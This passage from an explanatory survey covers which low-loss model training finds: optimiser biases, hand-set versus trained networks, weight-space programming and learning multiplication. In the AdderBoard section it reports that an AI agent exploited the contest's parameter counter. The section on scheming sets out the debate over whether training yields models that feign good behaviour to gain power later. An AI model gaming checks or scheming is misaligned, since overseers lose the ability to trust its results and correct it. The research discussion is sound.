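A companion result quantifies the gap when the target is a weighted sum of the squares of $d$ inputs. Rotating the inputs can turn targets of this form into any purely quadratic function, which has $d(d+1)/2$ coefficients to determine. With 1,000 inputs, a procedure with the rotation symmetry needs about 450,000 examples to bring its squared error below 10% of the target's average square, while 1,000 examples are enough for the convolutional design.

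Adam breaks the rotation symmetry because it rescales each weight separately. But shuffling the input coordinates the same way in every example still makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with Adam. Li and colleagues applied this weaker symmetry to the task of telling whether two white pixels in a black line of $d$ pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any procedure with the shuffling symmetry needs at least $d/10$ examples to get its error below a quarter, or 1,000 examples when the line has 10,000 pixels. The convolutional network, fitted to nine examples, solves the task perfectly with 99% probability.

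These tasks suit convolution. Li and colleagues labelled real photographs by which of two colour channels was stronger, and small convolutional networks still consistently beat fully connected ones with up to 10,000 units per layer.

The lower bounds assume symmetric starting weights. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) tried starting weights without that symmetry in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved copies during training. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computed the same function, then trained that network for another 100 epochs with all its weights free to change.

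The convolutional network reached about 72% test accuracy. A large fully connected network reached 55–57.5% from the usual random start and about 62.5% when it started from an untrained convolutional network. When it started from a copy of the convolutional network saved around epoch 20, it did better than the convolutional network itself. So the larger class contained better models than the one training found in the smaller class, and SGD could reach them, but not from the usual random start.

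Once released, the networks stayed close to where they began. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the size of the weights outside the original patches never exceeded 8% of the size of all the weights, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. The weights outside the patches were nearly useless alone but raised accuracy when combined with the convolutional weights. The released networks reached zero training loss, so the gap in accuracy came from which of the low-loss models training found.

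### When the loss favours the wrong model

In the cases above, the better model fits the training data as well as the other models. A correct model can also have a higher training loss than an incorrect one, as the muted solution did in the network for video and sound.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found an example in the language $a^nb^n$, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a small memory. They set the weights of an LSTM with three memory cells by hand, so that one cell goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. This network gives the right probabilities for the next symbol at every step, for any $n$.

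They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. No training string had more than 21 a's. The best trained network handled every string up to $n=72$. At 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. On strings up to $n=1{,}500$, its accuracy at the predictable steps was 77.3%.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir compared the objectives to find out whether a better search would have helped. The table gives the lowest value they found around each network. Cross-entropy measures the average surprise at the actual next symbol. The L1 penalty adds 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty adds 0.1 times the sum of their squares.

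| Objective | Hand-built | Best trained | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |
| *Test accuracy (%)* | 100 | 77.3 | 65.0 |

The three networks have nearly the same plain cross-entropy, with the least accurate one's slightly lower. Each string in this language gains another a and b with probability 0.7, so a string with $n\ge73$ comes up about once in 200 billion draws. Failing on such strings barely raises even the population loss, while matching the chance frequencies of 950 training strings slightly lowers the training loss.

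The penalties put the hand-built network at a further disadvantage because it uses weights of 127 to hold the LSTM's internal switches fully open or shut. Each of these weights adds about 1,600 to the L2 objective. The hand-built network would still have the worse objective under a weaker penalty, since the network trained without early stopping has both a lower cross-entropy and smaller weights.

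The hand-built network scores best only under minimum description length (MDL), which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data with its help. The encoding writes each weight as a fraction, so 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes many more bits than 127, although it is much smaller. The hand-built network had the lowest MDL score in the region that Lan, Chemla and Katzir plotted. They could examine only two-dimensional slices through the space of weights, so a wrong network with a better score may exist elsewhere.

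Gradient descent can't minimise description length, because the length changes in jumps as a weight varies. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on this objective for $a^nb^n$ and several harder languages. Many reached 100% accuracy, and the networks were simple enough to prove correct on inputs of any length.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training at a correct network, so that training did not have to find one. On three languages, gradient descent moved away from the correct weights with or without an L1 or L2 penalty. Both penalties raised the test loss in every case. Starting at a correct network is therefore not enough when moving away from it lowers the training objective.

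They also ran a genetic search, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the best scorers, on six languages. With no penalty beyond a size limit, the search ended with a test loss between 0.6% and 39.4% above the best possible. With MDL, it ended at most 2% above. The gap was much smaller when the search could change only the weights and not the layout, at most 1.3% on the three simplest languages. For two languages, MDL selected a network with a 2% higher test loss because it was about half as long.

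### The optimiser changes the solution

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by which functions they let training reach. Recurrent networks, for example, can in principle run any computer program. But gradients vanish on the way to some of those programs, so they suggest that the recurrent networks that gradient descent can reach may not be able to run every program.

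Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, from identical starting weights. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight affects the slope for others, left the network with better accuracy across all three tasks than SGD or AdamW (a variant of Adam). The network's internal representation also occupied fewer dimensions. They present this as an illustration of their argument, not as a new method.

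Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) give the fullest comparison in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They study Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for language models because it is fast, and start from its update rule. The gradient for a matrix of weights is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength. Gradient descent moves furthest along the strongest pattern, while Muon moves equally far along all of them.

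In a two-layer network without non-linear units, gradient descent from small weights learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and stalls near a saddle point before each. It learns a pattern of strength $s$ in time proportional to $1/s$. Spectral GD, an idealised version of Muon, avoids the saddles and learns all the patterns at once, each in time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while Spectral GD takes half as long.

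Learning one pattern at a time pushes training towards simple solutions first. Dragutinović and colleagues compared SGD, which learns this way, with Spectral GD, which does not, on a task with seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to map each number to a fixed answer through a shared layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of sources, and both methods fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also answered correctly on the 35 unseen pairings, but the Spectral GD network had memorised the training pairings separately and did poorly on the unseen ones.

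A small transformer showed the same difference with Muon itself. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but it did badly on −2 when trained with Muon.

Work on Adam seems to show the opposite. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) analyses two-layer ReLU networks that classify clusters of points. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary between the classes, whereas Adam learns a curved one that is closer to the best possible and does better on new data. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that the rule in one of the 2025 paper's experiments has an input that is informative on its own, which makes it easy for training to get started, whereas a strict parity has no such input.

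An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues helps to reconcile these results by showing that which optimiser has the better bias depends on the data. They added a pixel to each handwritten training digit, at a position that gave away the label, and then tested the networks on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger pattern, so SGD learned the shape first and did better than Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both the pixel and the shape.

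Researchers are beginning to work out what each optimiser favours. For classification, the margin is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example, and its value depends on how the size of the weights is measured. Earlier work showed that gradient descent favours a large margin when size means Euclidean length. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight, much as it chose $(5/3,5/3)$ above, and that Muon favours a large margin under a measure based on the strengths of the patterns in each weight matrix. Their proofs assume smooth networks and steps that shrink over time.

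Models that have learned different functions may have similar test scores. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes this in financial forecasting, where the signal is so weak that networks trained with different optimisers have statistically indistinguishable test losses.

### Counting arguments about scheming

A dispute in AI safety also concerns which low-loss model training returns. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for its own goals. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% for sufficiently capable, goal-directed models trained with ordinary methods, and called the number a gut estimate.

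Much of the case rests on a counting argument. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly any such goal gives it a reason to do well in training. So more kinds of schemer than non-schemer earn high reward, and, other things equal, SGD should find a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument: a schemer could seemingly arise in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think training avoids it.

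Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Functions that get those 992 right and almost everything else wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly, yet the trained network did well on new problems.

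The network can also reach functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to near-perfect training accuracy but below 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. These classifiers' weights were close to those of a network that ordinary SGD had trained to 98.5% test accuracy. Belrose and Pope trace the error of expecting training to find a bad function, because there are more of them, to the principle of indifference. This principle assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any, so its answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. They put the probability that schemers arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

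In the discussion below the essay, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others defended counting settings of the weights instead of functions. Training picks weights, and simple functions have more settings that compute them. For example, the three-weight model $u(vx+wx^2)$ computes the zero function at every point of the plane $u=0$, but it computes $x+x^2$ only along a curve. Counting this way can predict that networks generalise and still allow for many schemers. Another commenter objected that the conclusion then depends entirely on the weighting, because if simpler goals are more likely, the number of possible goals matters little.

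The comparison with addition is also weak in one respect, because new problems expose a network that has memorised its training set, but a schemer has a reason to do well on them. The success of deep learning on held-out data is therefore much stronger evidence against memorisation than against scheming. Carlsmith does, however, take seriously one objection to the argument for scheming, which is that SGD would have to turn an honest model into a schemer through tiny changes, each of which raises the reward.

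Belrose and Pope are right that counting the models that fit the data can't settle which kind training will find. In the task with seven sources, SGD and Spectral GD trained the same network on the same data, so the same perfect fits were available to both, yet they found different kinds of solution. But this doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, which would require knowing that training is strongly biased towards honest models. Belrose and Pope give only brief evidence for such a bias, noting for instance that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must switch behaviour on subtle cues.

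As the post *counting arguments in ai safety* states it, the counting argument is that the more numerous kind of model is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. The two sides disagree about whether training's implicit bias is such a reason. Researchers have measured that bias on digits and number cycles, where they can check the answers on unseen cases. A schemer's answers would match an honest model's until it saw a chance to act on its own goals, so the same kind of test could miss the difference.

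## How do trained networks compare with networks whose weights are set by hand?

On tasks with an exact rule, such as adding numbers or searching a graph, people have set weights by hand to build networks that are smaller or more accurate than trained ones. A hand-set network can also show whether training missed a better model in the class, which is rarely clear from data alone.

### What data reveal about the best model in a class

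Testing any one model on held-out examples gives an upper limit on the lowest population loss in its class, because the best model is at least as good as the one tested. A lower limit has to hold for every model in the class, including those nobody has tested. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) proved in *Are all models wrong?* that for very flexible classes a useful lower limit is impossible without assumptions about the source of the data.

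They call a method valid if, whatever the source, its lower limit is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A method that always returns zero is valid but useless. Suppose the class can fit $N$ random examples perfectly. Then any valid method that sees $n$ examples returns a limit above zero with probability at most

$$\alpha+\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

With $\alpha=5\%$, 1,000 examples and a class that can fit 10 million examples, that probability is at most 10%. A method that ignores the data and gives a positive answer at random one time in twenty already reaches 5%.

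To see why, we can draw $N$ examples from the true source and define a second source that produces only those $N$, all equally likely. The class contains a perfect model for the second source, so a valid method must return zero there at least 95% of the time. But a sample of $n$ examples from the second source looks like a sample from the true one unless some example is drawn twice, which happens with probability at most $n^2/2N$. The method must therefore return zero nearly as often on the true source.

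If the class can't fit the training data, multiplying the lowest training loss in the class by $\alpha$ gives a lower limit. This must be the lowest loss that any weights achieve, and training a neural network may end at a higher one. Between the two extremes, the answer depends on the class. Many real networks are probably in this range, since with 50,000 training examples, a class would have to be able to fit 25 billion examples to bring $n^2/2N$ down to 5%.

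A trained network's results rarely rule out a better model in its class. Setting the weights by hand can prove that one exists, as Lan and colleagues did with an LSTM for strings of a's and b's. If a hand-set network makes no mistakes on 10,000 new examples, its error rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

### The smallest transformer that adds

AdderBoard is a 2026 contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. Papailiopoulos, who runs it, had earlier asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters, or weights, and Codex's had 1,644.

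The contest requires the transformer to write the answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it may contain nothing specific to addition. A number that appears in several places in the network counts once toward the parameter total, and fixed position codes of the standard kind don't count. The contest lists trained and hand-set networks separately. In April 2026 the hand-set record was 10 parameters and the trained record was 62. Both networks got every test pair right.

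*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains how a hand-set network with 36 parameters works, which the leaderboard lists under the name alexlitz. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a design that handles the whole sum as a single number:

1. The format pads both inputs to ten digits and the answer to eleven. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average over earlier positions. Here the weight on a marker (the start, the plus sign or the equals sign) falls tenfold with each step away from it. This gives every digit its place value, and the values start again at each marker, so digits in the same column line up.
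2. The network multiplies each digit by its place value. Answer digits already written count as negative.
3. A second attention layer averages these products. The average is proportional to the remainder, which is the part of the sum the network has not yet written.
4. For each possible next digit $d$, the network measures how far the remainder is from $d+\tfrac12$ times the current place value, and it writes the closest digit.

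To add 47 and 85 with a three-digit answer, the network starts with a remainder of 132. In the hundreds place the candidates are 50, 150, 250 and so on, and 150 is closest, so the network writes 1. The remainder is now 32, and the closest candidate in the tens place is 35, so it writes 3. In the units place the remainder is 2, halfway between 1.5 and 2.5, so the design has to break the tie upwards to write 2.

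Adding the place values automatically carries digits from one column to the next, so this network needs no separate part to do it. However, holding an eleven-digit sum in one number requires 64-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 32-bit. The designer doubts that training could find this solution, partly because few people train in 64-bit and partly because the huge outputs would make training unstable.

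By October 2026 the hand-set figure had fallen to five parameters. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes an AI research agent that designed such a network from the rules alone, in eight minutes and for $1.05. The network passed all 10,010 tests, including ten edge cases. Its position code repeats every 11 positions, which suits inputs whose matching digits are 11 positions apart. It computes each carry from the digits it has already written. If a column holds the digits $x$ and $y$ and the answer digit is $z$, then $x+y-z$ is 9 or 10 when the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 when it didn't, so a single threshold can tell these cases apart.

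For networks this small, the parameter count depends heavily on the counting rules. The 36-parameter network has 95 non-zero weights, but the count of 36 excludes those that only copy a value. Its designer also published a nine-parameter version, *TinyAdder*, and acknowledged in a note that it stretches the rules. Ganesan gives the earlier record as ten under strict counting, or a disputed six, and reports that in a later session the agent exploited the parameter counter. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a sister contest, where frozen parameters and most other stored numbers also count.

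### Training a 57-parameter adder

The smallest trained network in these sources, from Zarechnev's *MicroAdder* (2026), has 57 parameters. Zarechnev started from a 242-parameter design and shrank it in twelve steps, with help from Claude. After each step, Zarechnev looked for trained weights that were close to zero or nearly equal to each other, fixed or merged them, and trained again from random weights. A restriction that failed at one size could work at another. Sharing one set of weights across the three normalisation steps cut the 170-parameter network's accuracy to 61.5%, but the 74-parameter network shared them and made no errors.

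The biggest improvement in training came from changing the data. The hardest sums have long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1. A carry travels from the last column through all ten in only about one in two billion random sums, so a network can get most training examples right without learning to handle long chains.

Zarechnev had been using examples with many carries for 30% of the training data and removing them once the network predicted more than 90% of digits correctly. Accuracy then fell without them, so they came back, and the cycle repeated. With a 75-parameter network, about one random start in ten succeeded. Zarechnev then raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. For the smallest networks, the share falls steadily from 80% to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000, according to the notes Zarechnev published with the code as evindor.

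With the new schedule, a 74-parameter network succeeded from all three random starts. At the old success rate of 10%, this would happen one time in a thousand, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But three successes out of three are also consistent with a true rate as low as 37%, so Zarechnev's claim of "100% of random seeds" is too strong. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev lists only one successful start.

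Zarechnev calls the difference in size between trained and hand-set networks the discoverability gap, and puts it at 1.43 times by comparing a trained network of 57 parameters with hand-set networks of 36 to 40. The ratio would be 5.7 against the April record of ten parameters and 11.4 against Ganesan's five. None of these ratios isolates the effect of training, because the networks also differ in design. The 62-parameter trained network uses three numbers for each token, the 10-parameter hand-set network uses two, and the two networks share weights differently. A cleaner test would train the 10-parameter design from random weights, but neither list includes such a run.

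A failed attempt to train a small network is also weak evidence that training can't succeed at that size. According to the contest's notes, several researchers saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but 17 of the 19 trained networks on the April list are smaller than that.

### Graph algorithms compiled into weights

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares hand-set and trained weights in graph networks, which store a short list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly update every node's list using its neighbours' lists. The hand-set weights come from neural compilation, which translates a program into weights that carry it out exactly.

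One of the compiled programs is Bellman-Ford, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The compiled network stores four numbers per node: the shortest distance found so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own label. At each round, every node attends to the neighbour that offers the shortest route. About 500 weights are enough. Saldyt and Kambhampati then trained networks of this minimal size from 1,024 random starts. With the design changes that make compilation easier, average accuracy on Bellman-Ford was 74%, and the best run reached 89%. The compiled weights show that a better setting exists, but training didn't find it.

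They also trained larger networks on two ways of exploring a graph, breadth-first search and depth-first search. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before backing up. The networks trained on graphs with up to 16 nodes, and the table gives their average accuracy on larger test graphs. Traces are records of an algorithm's intermediate steps, which the networks normally also learn to predict.

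| Training data | Breadth-first (%) | Depth-first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard traces | 94.8 | 11.8 |
| Longer breadth-first traces, simpler depth-first traces | 92.9 | 11.7 |
| No traces | 98.7 | 16.5 |

The middle row tests whether depth-first search is harder to learn only because its traces are longer and more complicated. Saldyt and Kambhampati made the breadth-first traces visit one neighbour at a time and cut the depth-first traces down to the essentials, but the difference remained.

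On graphs of the sizes used in training, both kinds of network scored about 99%. So training found weights that fit, but for depth-first search those weights didn't work on larger graphs. Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled only breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, so they didn't show that any weights in their design do better at depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi's partly hand-set transformer did learn depth-first search, but on graphs of a single size.

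To explain the difference, Saldyt and Kambhampati propose the NC-learnability hypothesis, which is that gradient descent learns parallel algorithms best. NC is the class of problems that a computer with many processors can solve very quickly by working in parallel. Breadth-first search is in NC, while researchers suspect that depth-first search is inherently sequential, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before.

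Saldyt and Kambhampati call the hypothesis preliminary, and three algorithms on one kind of network are not much evidence for it. Graph networks update all their nodes at once, which already favours parallel algorithms. They also suggest a different cause: compiled programs keep each variable in a single number, and such sparse solutions may be hard to find among many dense ones that are nearly as good. Being in NC also isn't enough to make a function learnable. Parity is in NC, because a parallel computer can multiply the inputs pair by pair, yet gradient descent from ordinary random weights fails on long parities.

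They draw further support from ALTA, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, which Peter Shaw and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Saldyt and Kambhampati report, the ALTA work compared two programs for parity:

- A sequential program goes through the bits and flips its answer at every 1. It works for any length.
- A sum-and-modulo program counts the 1s and then decides whether the count is odd or even.

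Trained transformers behaved like the sum-and-modulo program, although the sequential program is the perfect solution. This makes them less accurate on longer inputs, probably because a network can learn a list of which counts are odd, and that list lacks counts that never occurred in training. Saldyt and Kambhampati classify the sum-and-modulo program as parallel and the sequential one as inherently sequential. But NC, the class of problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel, classifies problems rather than programs, and both programs solve the same problem. The example therefore shows only that trained transformers tend to behave like the program with fewer sequential steps.

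### Language models that write weights

Setting weights by hand used to take an expert, or a compiler for one kind of network. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could read, build and change neural networks by working directly on their weights, which they called weight-space programming. The largest test so far is WEBench, which Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) introduced in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 kinds of task, such as building a network to a specification, repairing a damaged one or merging two into one. Astra could write and run programs to analyse the weights, but it could run a network at most 50 times and was not allowed to train or fit anything.

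Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts, or 83%. What fixed the right answer made a large difference:

| What determines the answer | Passed | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 | 271 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra never saw | 514 | 742 |

One task in the top row uses a network of about 20 units containing six counters. Astra had to find how many steps each output takes to start repeating. The answer could be more than $10^{13}$, but a single permitted run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods arithmetically. For example, two counters with periods of 7 and 9 return to their starting point together after 63 steps. Astra passed all 20 attempts without running the network.

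Of the 243 failures, 241 involved networks whose weights came from training, and in 228 the answer also depended on unseen data. Some of these failures came from reasoning errors that a test would have exposed. In one task, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier of 20 dog and cat breeds so that pairs of similar breeds became single classes. It used roughly the average of the two breeds' weights for all ten networks, and all ten failed. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for its own breed, 2 for the similar breed and 8 for some unrelated class. The averaged weights give the merged class a score of 6, so the network picks the unrelated class. Taking the larger of the two weights at every position gives a score of at least 10 if the values entering the layer are never negative. This rule passes on eight of the ten networks. When the task statement mentioned that the values are never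 negative, Astra found the rule itself.

The method can also work with learned weights. Astra passed 69% of the attempts that involved both learned weights and unseen data. In one task, it had to adapt a photo classifier to images with some of their colour values missing. The classifier stored statistics about its training photographs, which Astra used to estimate the missing values. Astra passed 49 of 50 attempts without seeing a photograph.

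Newer models already fail less often. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani picked the 30 attempts on which Astra did worst within ten kinds of task, and Astra 6.2 passed 29 of them, against 13 for Astra. Part of that gain comes from choosing Astra's worst results. The target networks had at most about 2.4 million weights, so the tests don't show what happens with networks the size of a language model.

Whether a network is attainable depends on the procedure used to look for it, and for some functions, such as long parities, weight-space programming can succeed where gradient descent fails. If the inputs that count in the parity are known, a language model can write down Shoshani and Shamir's formula. When it has only labelled examples, it can first run Gaussian elimination on them to identify those inputs. Weight-space programming also makes it much cheaper to find out whether a small design contains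 a solution, as the $1.05 adder shows.

Having a language model write the weights doesn't escape the hardness results that cover every efficient algorithm, such as those based on encryption, because a language model with a sandbox is still a computer with limited time. It also doesn't remove the need for data when nobody can state the rule. In one WEBench task, Astra writes a small classifier for two kinds of photograph, given only the names of the kinds. It passed one attempt in three, with a pass mark of 70% where guessing gives 50%. The ability to write weights came from training a much larger network on a lot of data, so gradient descent still contributes indirectly.

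Training a network further after setting its weights by hand can make it less accurate. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training their compiled graph networks, average accuracy fell to about 81%. The outcome depended on the order of the training examples, and the best run kept 100% accuracy.

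## What changes let training reach a model it had missed?

Residual connections let training reach good models in deep image networks, and Gradient-Blending did the same for networks that combine video and sound. Other successful changes alter the training signal, the layout of the data, the targets or the mix of examples, and most leave the network's design alone. In one case studied in unusual detail, the multiplication of two four-digit numbers, the same small network can get nearly every answer wrong or every answer right, depending on how it is trained.

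### Where plain training stalls

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write the product straight after the question, without any working. The training set had 80,800 problems, about a thousandth of all possible problems. A network with two layers and four attention heads got about 1% of new products right, and training for up to 60 passes through the data didn't help. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Both got about 80% of the individual digits right, so the errors were concentrated in a few places.

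To see where, take $8331\times5015$. Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that $a_0=1$ and $a_3=8$ in the first factor and $b_0=b_3=5$ in the second. Long multiplication puts the product $a_ib_j$ in column $i+j$. If $s_k$ is the sum of column $k$, the running sum $\hat c_k$ and the answer digit $c_k$ are

$$\hat c_k=s_k+\left\lfloor \hat c_{k-1}/10\right\rfloor,\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,$$

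where the half-brackets mean rounding down, which gives the carry. The last column of the table counts the digit products, out of 16, that can affect each answer digit.

| Column | Sum of digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Products that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 + 3 + 0 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 40 + 3 + 0 + 5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 10 |
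| 4 | 8 + 0 + 15 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 + 15 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 16 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Reading the answer digits from the bottom gives 41,779,965. The units digit depends on only one product. The leading digit formally depends on all 16 products, but the rough size of the two numbers nearly determines it, since $8\times5=40$ gives the 4. The middle digits depend on most of the products and have no such shortcut.

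The network followed this pattern in training, learning $c_0$ and $c_1$ almost at once, then $c_7$, and eventually $c_2$. It never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$. Their loss stayed flat even when they were the only digits still producing a gradient, and the same happened in the 12-layer network. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum. Their main evidence is the flat loss curve, but an extremely slow descent would look much the same, both here and in He's plain image networks.

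### Written steps that disappear

The two-layer design succeeded when Bai and colleagues trained it by implicit chain of thought, a method that Yuntian Deng and others had developed. At first, every training example contained the working between the question and the answer. For $12\times34$, the working is 48 + 360 (408), with the running total in brackets. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without any working.

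The network that succeeded has the same layers and heads as the one that failed, and it answers in the same way. So the hypothesis class already contained a model that does the task, and plain training missed it.

Bai and colleagues then worked out much of what the successful network does. In its first layer, each head at each position attends to one digit from each factor, and the network stores information about their product at that position without showing this calculation in the output. The second layer reads from the positions that hold the products it needs. To find $c_2$, for example, the network needs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$, $a_0b_2$ and the carry from column 1. It had stored $a_2b_0$ at the position of $b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$ at the position of $b_2$, and the products for the carry at the position of the first answer digit.

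Two tests support this account. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to the network's internal numbers, recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time, the early digits didn't affect the failed network's middle answer digits as they should have.

### A loss on the running sum

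This suggested a more direct repair. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum while the network wrote each answer digit. With $z_k^{h}$ for the prediction from head $h$, the new loss is

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^{h}-\hat c_k\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added part. In the example above, the targets for $z$ are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. It learned the digits from both ends inwards, with $c_5$ last. The readouts play no part when the network answers, so the hypothesis class was again unchanged.

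Training on the running sum probably succeeded because it rewards partial progress. Suppose the network has found every product in column 3 except the one equal to 3. Its running sum is then 46 instead of 49, which is close, and training can use the squared error to improve it. But 46 ends in 6 and the right digit is 9, so the answer loss barely distinguishes this network from one that is guessing. Long parities have the same difficulty in an extreme form.

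### Is the layout to blame?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem. Someone doing long multiplication on paper never has to look beyond the neighbouring column. In Wei's view, the need to combine distant digits is a "mirage" that comes from writing the numbers as a one-dimensional string and having the model answer in a fixed number of layers.

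To multiply two binary numbers, Wei writes them as a grid in which row $i$, column $j$ holds $a_ib_j$, with empty rows below for the carries. One rule then updates every cell repeatedly. Values outside the first column move one row down and one column left. In the first column, each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For $3\times3$, the first column goes from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 2, 1, 0, then to 1, 0, 2, 0, and then to 1, 0, 0, 1. Read from the bottom, that is 1001, the binary form of 9.

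A convolutional network with 321 weights learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. When Wei applied the network repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error, in tests on 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Training succeeded from all ten random starts. Bai and colleagues tested only products of two four-digit numbers, so Wei has much stronger evidence that a network learned a general method.

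But Wei changed more than the layout. The grid already holds every digit product, and plain training in Bai's experiments failed at finding and combining those products. Wei also trained the network on single steps, giving it random intermediate grids and the correct next grid for each, so the training signal contained every step of the algorithm. The network can apply its rule thousands of times, while Bai's small transformer has two layers to compute each answer digit. Wei's binary carries are also simpler than Bai's decimal ones.

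Wei's comparisons suggest that the layout alone does not explain the success. Transformers with 6,625 weights, given the same grid and training, learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. The layout helped only in a network whose rule works the same way at every grid size.

The two accounts conflict less than Wei suggests. Bai and colleagues explain why one training procedure fails with one layout, and Wei shows that a different procedure with a different layout avoids the difficulty. Wei is right that the difficulty therefore comes from the whole setup rather than from multiplication. But Wei's network belongs to a different hypothesis class, so its success doesn't show how to get Bai's transformer to learn the task.

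Experiments that keep the one-dimensional string and train only on answers better isolate the effect of the layout. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer network on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits. The table gives its accuracy at multiplying two four-digit numbers.

| Format | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
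| Ordinary | 8 |
| Answer written backwards | 28 |
| Zeros added so that all numbers have equal length | 73 |
| Both | 100 |

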